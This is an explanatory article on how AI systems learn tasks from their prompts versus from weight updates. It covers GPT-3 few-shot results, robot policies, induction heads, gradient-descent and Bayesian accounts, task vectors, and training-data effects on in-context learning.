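# In-context learning and learning in the weights: how AI systems acquire new task skills

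## What are the two ways an AI system can learn a new task?

The AI systems that now write software, answer questions or steer robot arms are neural networks, which use long chains of arithmetic to turn an input, such as text or camera images, into an output, such as the next word or movement. The output depends on the network's weights and its context. The weights, also known as parameters, are the numbers that the arithmetic multiplies and adds, and a large model has billions of them. The context is everything the model receives when it acts, including instructions, examples, documents, observations and its own earlier steps. The prompt is the part of the context that a person or a program supplies.

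In-weights learning is a change in behaviour that comes from training, which alters the weights. In-context learning is a change in behaviour on a task that comes from information in the context, while the weights stay the same. A developer who wants new behaviour can therefore change either the weights or the context.

### Changing the weights

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. Calculus then yields the gradient, which states for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of examples:

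$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\alpha$ for the step size. Pre-training repeats this step over a huge general collection of text, images or robot recordings. Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model further on data for a particular task, and it comes in two main kinds.

Imitation uses demonstrations, which are records of the task being done. For a robot, a demonstration pairs sensor readings with the actions that someone took, and the loss can be as simple as the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions at each moment. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts without a record of correct actions, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In GRPO, a widely used version for language models, the model attempts the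 same task several times, and each attempt counts as good or bad relative to the group's average score. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, used GRPO with 16 attempts per round on agents that repair code and query databases.

### Changing the context

In 2020, fine-tuning was the normal way to get a language model to do a specific task, and it typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used far fewer examples with GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion weights. They put solved examples in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, and let the model continue the text. They called this "few-shot" learning when the prompt held several examples (usually 10 to 100, as many as fitted in the model's window of 2,048 word fragments),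 "one-shot" with a single example and "zero-shot" with only an instruction. They did not update the model's weights in any of these settings.

On the TriviaQA question set, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score matched the best fine-tuned systems that also answered without looking anything up. GPT-3 still did poorly on some other tests even with several examples, including one that tests whether one sentence follows from another.

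Brown and colleagues described two loops. In the outer loop, pre-training slowly changes the weights and builds up a broad stock of skills. In the inner loop, which they call in-context learning, the model adapts to whatever task the current text presents as it processes that text. In-context learning therefore always depends on weights shaped by earlier training. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The researcher Sewon Min, in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, would reserve the word "learning" for gradient updates.

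### One formula, and a robot that packs parts

The two routes fit into a single expression, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, use throughout their survey of the field:

$$A_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, C_t)$$

The policy $\pi$ is the part of an agent or robot that chooses the next action. At step $t$ it draws $A_t$, a short block of upcoming actions, from a probability distribution. That distribution depends on the weights $\theta$, the history $h_t$ of what the robot has observed and done in the current attempt, and the task information $C_t$, which may be an instruction, a demonstration, a correction or a retrieved memory. Both $h_t$ and $C_t$ are context in the wide sense above, but separate symbols distinguish what the robot is taught from the record of its current attempt. Fine-tuning replaces $\theta$ with new weights $\theta_{\text{task}}$.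 In-context learning puts new information into $C_t$ and keeps the weights fixed while the robot is working, so $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t = \theta_0$.

Suppose a robot packs kits of metal parts. It can already grasp every part, and it usually loads the bushings first and puts the plates on top. The factory's managers now want it to load the plates first.

To retrain it, staff first record many examples of people or robots packing plates first. Training software splits the recordings into pairs of observation and action, then runs gradient steps until the network predicts a reach towards the plates when shown an empty tray. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of these steps to learn a new task, according to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. Staff can delete the recordings after training. The robot will still pack plates first after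 a power cut, as will every other robot that loads the new weights. To restore the old order, staff have to load a saved copy of the old weights or train the network again.

To prompt the robot, someone records the job once and places the recording in $C_t$. There is no training run, so the weights stay the same. When the robot looks at the same empty tray, reaching towards the plates is now the more likely action because the recording is among its inputs. If the recording is missing the next morning, the robot goes back to starting with the bushings.

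The two methods also store what is learned in different forms. The prompt holds a record of one particular job, which a person can inspect, edit or withdraw, while the weights hold millions of small adjustments, none of which a person could read as "plates first". Mirtaheri and colleagues write that experience in the context is usable on the next task, but it takes up limited room and the model must process it again whenever it acts. Weights take up no room in the context, but changing them takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can damage others. In severe cases, known as catastrophic forgetting, a model loses earlier abilities as it trains on something new.

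### Five places where the new order could sit, and a sixth

The two ways are harder to separate in real systems, which have more than one kind of memory. Huang and colleagues distinguish five places where a robot can store what it has learned, and they treat changes to the surrounding software as a further case. Researchers can test whether a behaviour depends on a particular store by removing that store, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

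| Where the new order sits | What that is in the packing robot | How long it lasts | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied context | The recording in the prompt | While it stays in the prompt | Remove it, or swap in another order |
| Recurrent state | A running numerical summary that the network updates at each step | Until someone clears it | Clear the state |
| Retrieved episodes | Records of past jobs in an archive outside the model | Until someone deletes them | Block retrieval |
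| Fast weights | A small set of weights that changes during the job | Until they return to their starting values | Restore the starting values |
| Lastingly updated weights | The network after fine-tuning | Until further training or a reload | Reload the old weights |
| Harness | The code that selects recordings and calls the robot's tools | Until someone reverts the code | Run the same model in the old harness |

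Where information is stored does not determine how long it lasts, although treating weights as long-term memory and context as short-term memory often works as a rule of thumb. A robot can use an archive of past jobs for years without any gradient steps. The same is true of a skill file, a written procedure that the software puts into the context when a task requires it. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) therefore classifies skill files, retrieval and scratchpads as changes to the context, however permanent the files are.

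Fast weights are the awkward case. In Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, most of a robot policy's weights stay frozen in use while a small network inside it takes a gradient step at every moment of the run:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \nabla_W \lVert f_W(K_t) - V_t \rVert^2$$

$K_t$ and $V_t$ are two encodings of the robot's current input, and $\eta$ is the step size. As the fast weights $W$ learn to predict one encoding from the other, they become a compressed record of the run so far. At the start of the next run, they reset to $W_0$, a value fixed by training. Updating some weights during use, on data from the current task, is called test-time training.

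Jiang and colleagues showed this robot one video of a person assembling a toy circuit in an arrangement absent from its training, and it built the circuit in 6 of 10 trials. They call the result "in-context" imitation. It does not quite fit the definition above, because gradient descent changed some weights, but those changes are wiped at every new run, so it behaves much more like context than like fine-tuning. Their comparison system, which kept its history in a recurrent state of fixed size and used no gradient descent during use, completed 0 of 10. Ten trials is few, but both systems had the same video, and only the video showed which arrangement to build, since the instruction was always just "assemble circuit".

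The harness is the software around a model that assembles its context, gives it tools and carries out its actions. *Meta-Harness* (2026) cites a sixfold gap in performance on one benchmark from changing the harness around a fixed model. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model studies its failures and proposes edits to its harness, while its weights stay the same. A packing robot could improve in the same way if a program learned to fetch the right recording at the right moment. The improvement would come from the harness, so someone who looked only at the weights or the latest prompt would miss its cause.

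### What the removal tests can establish

Huang and colleagues collect several comparisons of this sort. One navigation system, NOLO, receives a video of the building it has to move through. In simulation, it succeeded 43.65% of the time with the video and 33.58% without it, so about ten points came from the supplied context and the rest from the weights and whatever the robot saw on its way. Another system, Zeva, keeps a memory of earlier interactions, and switching that memory on added 10 to 20 points on five real tasks.

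Removal tests can mislead. If the packing robot already favoured plates first, deleting the recording would change nothing, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the robot ignores recordings. Swapping in a recording of the opposite order is a better test. The finished kit contains the same parts either way, so the tester has to check the tray while it is half full. The tray has to be empty at the start of each trial, because plates already in it would give away part of the order. Clearing the recurrent state also proves little if the archive holds the same information.

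When a robot gets several attempts, it may also succeed later simply by having had more chances. The survey's remedy is to compare success on the same attempt, number $n$, with earlier memory kept and with it cleared:

$$\Delta_n^{\text{reuse}} = S_n^{\text{keep}} - S_n^{\text{reset}}$$

Another approach is to choose a task that the weights are unlikely to contain. *ICLWorld* (2026) does this with customised and often counter-intuitive rules that appear only in the context.

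### "One-shot" does not name a route

A system that learns a task from one example is called "one-shot", whether it takes the example as an input or uses it to change its weights. Two robotics papers from 2017 illustrate these two methods. In *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), the policy received a demonstration of block stacking as an input, along with the current observation, and its weights stayed the same. *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2017) used a single demonstration to compute a gradient step that updated the weights, after training the network on many other tasks so that one such step would be enough. Clearing the input would therefore remove the new skill from Duan's system, while Finn's system would keep it until the old weights were restored.

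In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics language model on a single problem and raised its score on the MATH500 test from 36.0% to 73.6%. This was in-weights learning on a large scale, because the model attempted the problem 1,024 times for every training step.

The term "few-shot" is also ambiguous. For GPT-3, it meant putting examples in the prompt without updating the weights. Generalist AI uses it for updating the weights with ten gradient steps on five minutes of recordings, and reserves "one-shot" for a demonstration in the context of its robot model.

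### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

Duan and colleagues split teaching a robot into two problems: communication, which is getting across what the task is, and dexterity, which is having the movements to carry it out. The packing robot already had the movements and needed only to learn what the task was, so one recording was enough.

Suppose the new kit also includes a bearing that must be pressed into a tight housing, and the robot has never pressed parts together. The recording shows the press clearly, but every movement still has to come from $\pi_\theta$. If the weights cannot produce a controlled push, a clearer recording will not help. Huang and colleagues match teaching to unclear requirements, observation or trial contact to uncertain physical conditions, and further skill learning or a better controller to missing movements. A tester can check whether an unclear requirement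 is causing the failure by specifying the task completely. If the robot still fails, it lacks the ability or information about the physical conditions.

The boundary between knowing how a task is done and being able to do it is not sharp. A robot can use context to combine and adjust movements it already has into a new motion, and when it feels a part stick, that information enters the context and helps it carry out the task. Still, a prompt may supply only knowledge of the task, without the skill to perform it.

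*WHALE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in systems without a body. It compares automatic search over harness changes with weight updates. On a search-based question-answering task, changing the harness matched the best accuracy of weight updates with 5.79% as many attempts. On mathematics, changing the harness reached 0.42% accuracy, compared with 15.42% for weight updates. Better retrieval can give a model a missing fact, but it helps much less when the model cannot work through the problem.

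A model can also state the right action and then not take it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma2 models, which are small by current standards, choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown payoffs. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even when it was correct, 64% of their actions were greedy, meaning they pressed the best button found so far when they should have explored. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning and rewards narrowed this gap.

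However, a weight update does not always add an ability. In another run by Wang and colleagues, the single training example was an algebra problem that the base model could already almost solve, and for some training examples much of the gain may have come from fixing the format of the model's answers. Generalist AI found that ten gradient steps on a new task changed its robot model's weights by less than 0.15%, and it interprets this as slightly rearranging knowledge the model already had. Training can build a skill that no prompt could supply, but it can also teach the model something that a prompt could have supplied with less computation.

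## How can a model learn from its prompt when its weights do not change?

A spreadsheet formula that averages a column gives a new answer when the numbers change, even though the formula stays the same. A language model's weights act like a very large formula, and the prompt supplies some of the numbers. This explains why different prompts produce different behaviour. It is harder to explain how a fixed formula can extract a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case.

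### Attention

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately.

An attention layer contains several heads. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three matrices of weights, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head compares the query of token $j$ with the key of every token up to that point by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. It then converts these scores into positive fractions that add up to one, an operation called softmax, and mixes the values in those proportions:

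$$\text{output}_j = \sum_i a_{ij} v_i, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_j \cdot k_i}}{\sum_m e^{q_j \cdot k_m}}$$

The layer adds the result to the vector of token $j$. Training fixed the matrices, but the fractions $a_{ij}$ depend on the text, so they work like connections that the network computes anew for each prompt.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced a simple form of in-context learning to a pair of attention heads in different layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, illustrates this learning with the sequence A B C A B, where the natural next token is C.

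1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The vector at C now records that B came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the final B. This query matches keys that record a preceding B, so most of the attention goes to C.
3. The induction head copies what it finds there, which raises the probability of C as the next token.

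The circuit works on random sequences absent from the training data because it matches tokens with each other and doesn't need memorized word pairs. It can also make a model wrongly expect an earlier pattern to repeat. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears, and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once induction heads had formed during training.

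Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which is a broader notion than learning a task from examples. In models with more than one layer, this measure jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) early in training, during the same period that induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, barely improved. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the preceding token, one-layer models improved too. Removing the induction heads from small models built only from attention layers eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not run removal experiments on the largest models, so the evidence for those models was correlational.

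The same heads can also match on categories, which makes them useful for more than literal copying. One head in a model of 13 billion weights handled lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right type. Four years later, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traced how three models of three to four billion weights attach one of two labels to a new example, even when the labels are invented words. It describes some of the heads involved as "induction heads keyed on a class".

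Induction heads are probably only part of the mechanism in larger models. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Crosbie and Shutova (2025) in which removing the strongest induction heads significantly worsened in-context learning. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) summarises a comparison of twelve models by Yin and Steinhardt (2025). They found that a different group of heads, which carry a summary of the task, mattered more for learning from examples, and that the difference was largest in big models.

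### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Copying cannot give an answer that is absent from the prompt. If the examples are the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input is 3, the answer should be 6, which is not in the prompt. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can compute such an answer, and that the computation is identical to a step of training.

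Take the training first. A model with one weight predicts $\hat{y} = wx$, and its loss on the examples is $L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$. The gradient is $\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)x_i$, which equals $-\sum_i y_i x_i$ when $w$ starts at zero. One gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore gives $w' = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. For a query $x_q$, the updated model predicts

$$w' x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

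The dot allows for inputs that are vectors, for which the derivation is the same.

A linear attention head, which is an attention head without the softmax, can compute exactly the sum above without any change to its weights. It does so when its matrices set each example's key to its input $x_i$, its value to its output $y_i$, and the query to $x_q$, and the head's output is scaled by $\eta$.

With $\eta = 0.2$, training gives a slope of $0.2 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$ and a prediction of $2 \times 3 = 6$. Attention gives $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$. The slope of 2 is never stored anywhere in the attention version. (Von Oswald and colleagues average over the examples, so their $\eta$ would be 0.4 here.)

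The step size has to suit the data. With the pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8), which lie on the same line, the same $\eta$ gives a slope of 8 and a prediction of 24. Since $\eta$ sits in the layer's weights, training has to tune it to the inputs the layer is likely to receive. In the layers that von Oswald and colleagues trained, errors grew when inputs went beyond the training range, in the same way as those of real gradient descent.

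The researchers had built the matrices by hand, so they also checked whether training would find them. They trained a single linear-attention layer on a steady stream of new regression problems with ten examples each. After a simple rescaling, the learned matrices matched the hand-built ones. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps and matched a faster variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs. The match was looser when the researchers restored softmax.

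Ordinary text also puts an input and its output in separate tokens. A two-layer network trained on that format learned to merge neighbouring tokens in its first layer, much as the early head in the induction circuit does, and then to perform one gradient step. These results come from small networks and simple regression, and they do not establish that a large model handles text this way.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

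A more general result comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. It covers ordinary attention with any prompt. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output at the query token $x$ alone, $A(C,x)$ the output when the context $C$ is also present, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network that follows. The network gives the same output without the context if $W$ changes by

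$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,(A(C,x) - A(x))\,A(x)^T}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

The check takes one line, because $A(x)^T A(x) = \lVert A(x)\rVert^2$:

$$(W + \Delta W)A(x) = WA(x) + W(A(C,x) - A(x)) = WA(C,x)$$

$\Delta W$ is a very restricted kind of change because it has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a single column and a single row. In real transformers, part of the signal bypasses the feed-forward network, and an exact match also requires a change to a bias vector. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the versions with the context and with altered weights agreed to within about a millionth.

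Fine-tuning produces one weight change that serves every query, whereas here each query token needs its own $\Delta W$, so the prompt is not training the model in the same sense. Suppose the vectors have only one entry and $W = 5$. If the context raises $A$ from 2 to 6 for one query, $\Delta W$ is $5 \times 4 / 2 = 10$. If the same context raises $A$ from 4 to 8 for another query, $\Delta W$ is $5 \times 4 / 4 = 5$. The computer never calculates $\Delta W$, and the model has stored no skill, since without the prompt $A(C,x)$ equals $A(x)$ and $\Delta W$ is zero.

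The formula also holds for a network with random weights, which learns nothing useful from a prompt, so it cannot explain why trained models do. Dherin and colleagues describe the effect of successive tokens as a series of gradient steps, but they acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written that way with a suitably chosen loss. Their experiment on linear regression is better evidence, because the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning on the same examples.

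### Inferring the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, considered what a good predictor of text should do with a prompt, without examining the circuits involved. Documents have hidden patterns, which the researchers call concepts. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the pattern from the text so far. After statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by the start of a sentence about Marie Curie, GPT-3's most likely continuation is "Polish".

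In Bayesian terms, the model weighs every concept $\theta$ by its probability given the prompt:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose "state the occupation" starts out nine times as probable as "state the nationality", and each example is ten times as probable if the task is "state the nationality". The odds in favour of nationality are then 10 to 9 after one example and 100 to 9, or about 92%, after two. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the right concept becomes the most probable as examples accumulate, even though a string of unrelated examples looks unlike any normal document.

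Tests of the theory used small networks trained on artificial documents with five hidden patterns. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the prompts followed patterns absent from training. It did not require attention. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a recurrent network reached 95.8% accuracy, while the largest transformer reached 84.7%.

The proof assumes that the prompt's concept belongs to the family the model trained on. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) likewise treats pre-training as a mixture of tasks, and concludes that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. That conclusion depends a good deal on the same assumption.

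There is also evidence that real models are at best roughly Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study in which language models violated the martingale property, which requires a forecaster's predictions to stay the same on average when new data match what the forecaster already expected.

### Task vectors

If a model infers a task from its examples, something inside it should represent that task. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for such a representation. For example, a prompt might pair words with their opposites. To get a task vector, researchers record the model's internal vector at the last token, after it has processed the examples. They then run the model on a new word without any examples and insert the recorded vector partway through the network. The model tends to produce the opposite of the new word.

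To find the attention heads that produce a function vector, researchers scramble the labels in the examples so that the model fails, then look for heads whose usual output restores the right answer. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* found that adding the vector had the strongest effects in the largest models and almost no effect in late layers. It concludes that these vectors are "references to functions", which would mean that the examples point to a computation the weights already contain.

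That reading may be too simple. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. If so, it would carry content from the prompt as well as a pointer. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) adds that finding task information inside a model does not show which parts of the intended concept its behaviour reflects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* found that, in three small models, some of the attention heads most sensitive to the task make the correct answer less likely.

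### Where the explanations differ

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Removing a few specific heads destroys the learning, and a familiar word with a new successor causes errors | Removal experiments in small models, and more limited support in large ones |
| Gradient descent | Numerical answers follow the update formula, including its errors on rescaled inputs | A close match in small networks trained on regression |
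| Bayesian inference | Examples of a concept outside the training family do not help, however many there are | Failure on new patterns in small networks trained on five |
| Task vectors | Inserting one vector reproduces the behaviour without the examples | Successful transfers in language models |

The table leaves out the formula of Dherin and colleagues because it is true whatever the model does. The four explanations in the table can all be true at once. For example, Bayesian inference describes what a model computes, and attention heads could carry out that computation. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found four separate circuits for in-context learning in networks that predict the next state of a sequence. One is a generalised induction head, which gathers statistics from the context. Another first identifies the task and then looks up what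 to predict.

### Does a prompt teach a skill or select one?

The Bayesian account and task vectors both support an old objection, that a prompt only selects a skill the weights already hold. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) made the best-known case for it in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3, with 16 solved examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences did more damage, lowering scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. They wrote that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels. In a broader sense the models did learn, since they picked up the format, the kind of input and the set of possible answers.

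Random labels are a weak test, though. In a task with two classes, about half of them are right by chance, and the wrong ones suggest no alternative rule, so even a model that could learn a new rule from its prompt might sensibly fall back on what it knew. Labels that are all wrong are a better test because, with two classes, they give the model the opposite rule to learn. Min and colleagues also tested all-wrong labels, on smaller models. Most of the benefit of the examples usually remained, although one model lost nearly 10 points on classification.

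Larger models were more likely to follow the labels in their examples, even when those labels were wrong. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the example labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative", and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that followed the reversal perfectly would score far below 50%. Small models' scores barely changed, which suggests they mostly ignored the reversal, and GPT-3 dropped only to the level of guessing. A later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, so more than three quarters of its answers followed the reversed labels.

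Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no meaning related to the task. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored close to chance with 8 or 62 billion weights and well above it with 540 billion. Further training on instructions made PaLM better at learning meaningless labels but less likely to follow reversed ones.

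These models are old, but the pattern has held in later ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that reversing the labels usually made LLaMa and Falcon models perform significantly worse, which could not happen if the models ignored the labels. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same effect of model size in other model families.

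*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) presents small models as a counterexample because only about 52% of their answers on film reviews followed the reversed labels. That is close to guessing and fits the earlier results for small models. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but the rate could not have been anything else, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite.

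A defender of selection can reply that "judge the review, then say the opposite" combines two skills the model already had. The same goes for "foo" and "bar". The prompt supplies the link between a label and a class, but the model could probably tell good reviews from bad ones beforehand. This reply works less well for another of Wei and colleagues' tests, in which large models learned to sort numerical inputs into two classes by an arbitrary linear rule. The models could not have learned from their training data which rule the experimenters had picked.

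One could still describe the model as selecting that rule from all possible linear rules, just as the attention layer in the earlier example "selects" a slope of 2 from all possible slopes. Because the set is infinite and only the examples identify the rule, this kind of selection works the same way as fitting a line to data. The disagreement is therefore largely about how wide a family of tasks the weights cover. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, training included only five patterns, so a prompt can do little more than choose among them. A network trained on a new regression problem at every step instead acquires a procedure that works for problems that were not in its training data. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* found that even the circuit that recognises tasks can sometimes handle new ones, though under much stricter conditions than the generalised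 induction head.

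## What makes a model rely on its prompt rather than on its weights?

When a model has memorised an answer that also appears in its prompt, its output looks the same whichever source it used. To tell which source a model relies on, researchers train small transformers on tasks that can be solved using either one, then test them on cases that can be solved using only one.

### A task with two solutions

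Most of this work builds on an experiment by Stephanie Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. The experiment uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. The network receives eight images, each followed by its label, a number, and then has to predict the label of a ninth image, the query. Each character normally keeps the same label throughout training.

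In a "bursty" sequence, the query's character appears three times among the eight examples. The network can copy the label from those examples or recall it from earlier sequences. A second character also appears three times, so the network can't find the answer just by picking the most frequent label in the prompt. The remaining sequences contain characters picked at random, so their prompts rarely help.

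The test for in-context learning shows the network four drawings of each of two characters that were absent from training. The experimenters assign the labels 0 and 1 to them at random, so the weights cannot contain the answer, and guessing between the two is right 50% of the time. The test for in-weights learning uses familiar characters with their usual labels, but leaves the query's character out of the examples. Guessing among the roughly 1,600 labels will almost always be wrong.

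### Training data that favour the prompt

As the share of bursty sequences rose, in-context learning became stronger and in-weights learning weaker. Burstiness was not enough without a large number of characters. With 90% bursty sequences, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and reduced memorisation, and increasing it to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the images continued the trend. With more characters, each one appears less often, so the network has fewer chances to memorise it. This explains only part of the effect, because the network with 1,600 characters memorised more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each.

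Two other changes had a similar effect. In one, each character had several possible labels and kept the same label only within a sequence. In the other, the drawings of each character varied more. The second result surprised Chan and colleagues because varied drawings make the whole task harder. But the variation hampered memorising more than copying from the prompt.

Ordinary text has all these properties. A surname may be rare in the language and still appear ten times in one article, and a word with several meanings usually keeps one of them throughout a document. This could explain why GPT-3 learned from its prompts although nobody had designed its training for that purpose.

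The architecture mattered too. Recurrent networks of similar size never did better than guessing on the in-context test, but Xie and colleagues' experiment showed that this does not hold for recurrent networks in general.

### Both strategies in one network

Most of these networks were good at one strategy and poor at the other, whereas a large language model can recall the capital of France and also use a word that the prompt has just defined. Chan and colleagues looked for data that would produce both abilities. They made some characters much more common than others, following a Zipf distribution, in which the item at rank $x$ appears with probability

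$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, all items are equally common. With $\alpha = 1$, roughly the skew of word frequencies in natural languages, the second most common item appears half as often as the first, and the tenth appears a tenth as often.

Networks trained with $\alpha = 0$ relied on the prompt and memorised nothing. At $\alpha = 1$ they did well on both tests, recalling the ten most common characters and using the prompt for new ones. With more skew, they did not learn in context. Skew therefore makes a few items common enough to memorise and, if it is moderate, leaves enough rare ones to keep the prompt useful, but it does not favour the prompt by itself.

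Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, dispute that $\alpha = 1$ produces both abilities in a single network. They compared small transformers with 530 people over several experiments. The screen showed a query image inside a ring of seven images and seven digits. One image in the ring matched the query, and the correct digit always lay three steps clockwise from it. Nobody told the participants this rule, but they received feedback after each of 150 training trials. They could discover the rule or memorise a digit for each image.

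Four groups of about 30 people trained with different amounts of repetition. At $\alpha = 0$ every query image was new, while at $\alpha = 4$ a single image accounted for 139 of the 150 trials. The groups did about equally well in training. On new images, where only the rule helped, the group without repetition then scored 85.7% and the group with the most repetition scored 17.0%. On familiar images without a copy in the ring, where only memory helped, they scored 7.3% and 97.4%, respectively. Chance was about 10%.

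The transformers switched strategy at about the same point as the people, near $\alpha = 1$. There, some networks learned the rule and others memorised, but no single network mastered both, even with up to ten layers. An average over networks can therefore suggest an ability that none of them has. The disagreement with Chan and colleagues remains open because the tasks and scoring differ. Chan and colleagues counted only the two labels shown in the prompt, so a network could pass that test even if its top choice among all labels was neither of those two.

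Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield got better results with a different mixture, drawing half the queries evenly from all images and half from a skewed distribution with $\alpha = 2$. About 62% of the networks and 34% of the people then learned both strategies.

The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied images first and repeated ones later learned the rule better than people who saw them in the reverse order, and memorised just as well. Transformers lost whichever strategy they had learned in the first half of training as they acquired the other, which is a small case of catastrophic forgetting.

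### In-context learning can fade

A network can also lose in-context learning as training continues, even if its training data stay the same. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the Omniglot experiment with up to 50 million training steps, a hundred times as many as before. Every sequence was bursty, so the prompt always contained the answer. Accuracy on the in-context test rose and then declined while the training loss kept falling, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline.

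Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the fading of in-context learning. Wider networks, which have longer vectors, lost the ability more slowly, and so did networks trained on more characters. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, but with an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, was the most effective remedy. At the right strength, it stopped the decline for as long as the researchers trained the networks, though these networks memorised little or nothing.

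It is odd that a network stops copying from the prompt when copying already solves the task. Singh and colleagues suggest that this copying is never quite exact, because softmax always leaves some attention on the wrong tokens, and that memorised answers can eventually become more certain. They also found signs that the two strategies compete for capacity in the network. Penalising large weights in the feed-forward or image-processing layers, where memorised links are probably stored, reduced the fading of in-context learning, but doing so in the attention layers did not.

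### Rivals that share parts

A follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), showed that in-context learning can be replaced by a strategy that still depends partly on the prompt. The network had two attention layers and saw only two labelled examples per prompt. Suppose character X had label 24 throughout training and character Y had label 25, and a test prompt swaps them. Early in training, the network follows the prompt and answers 25 for X. Late in training, it answers 24. But if 24 does not appear anywhere in the prompt, the late network does little better than guessing.

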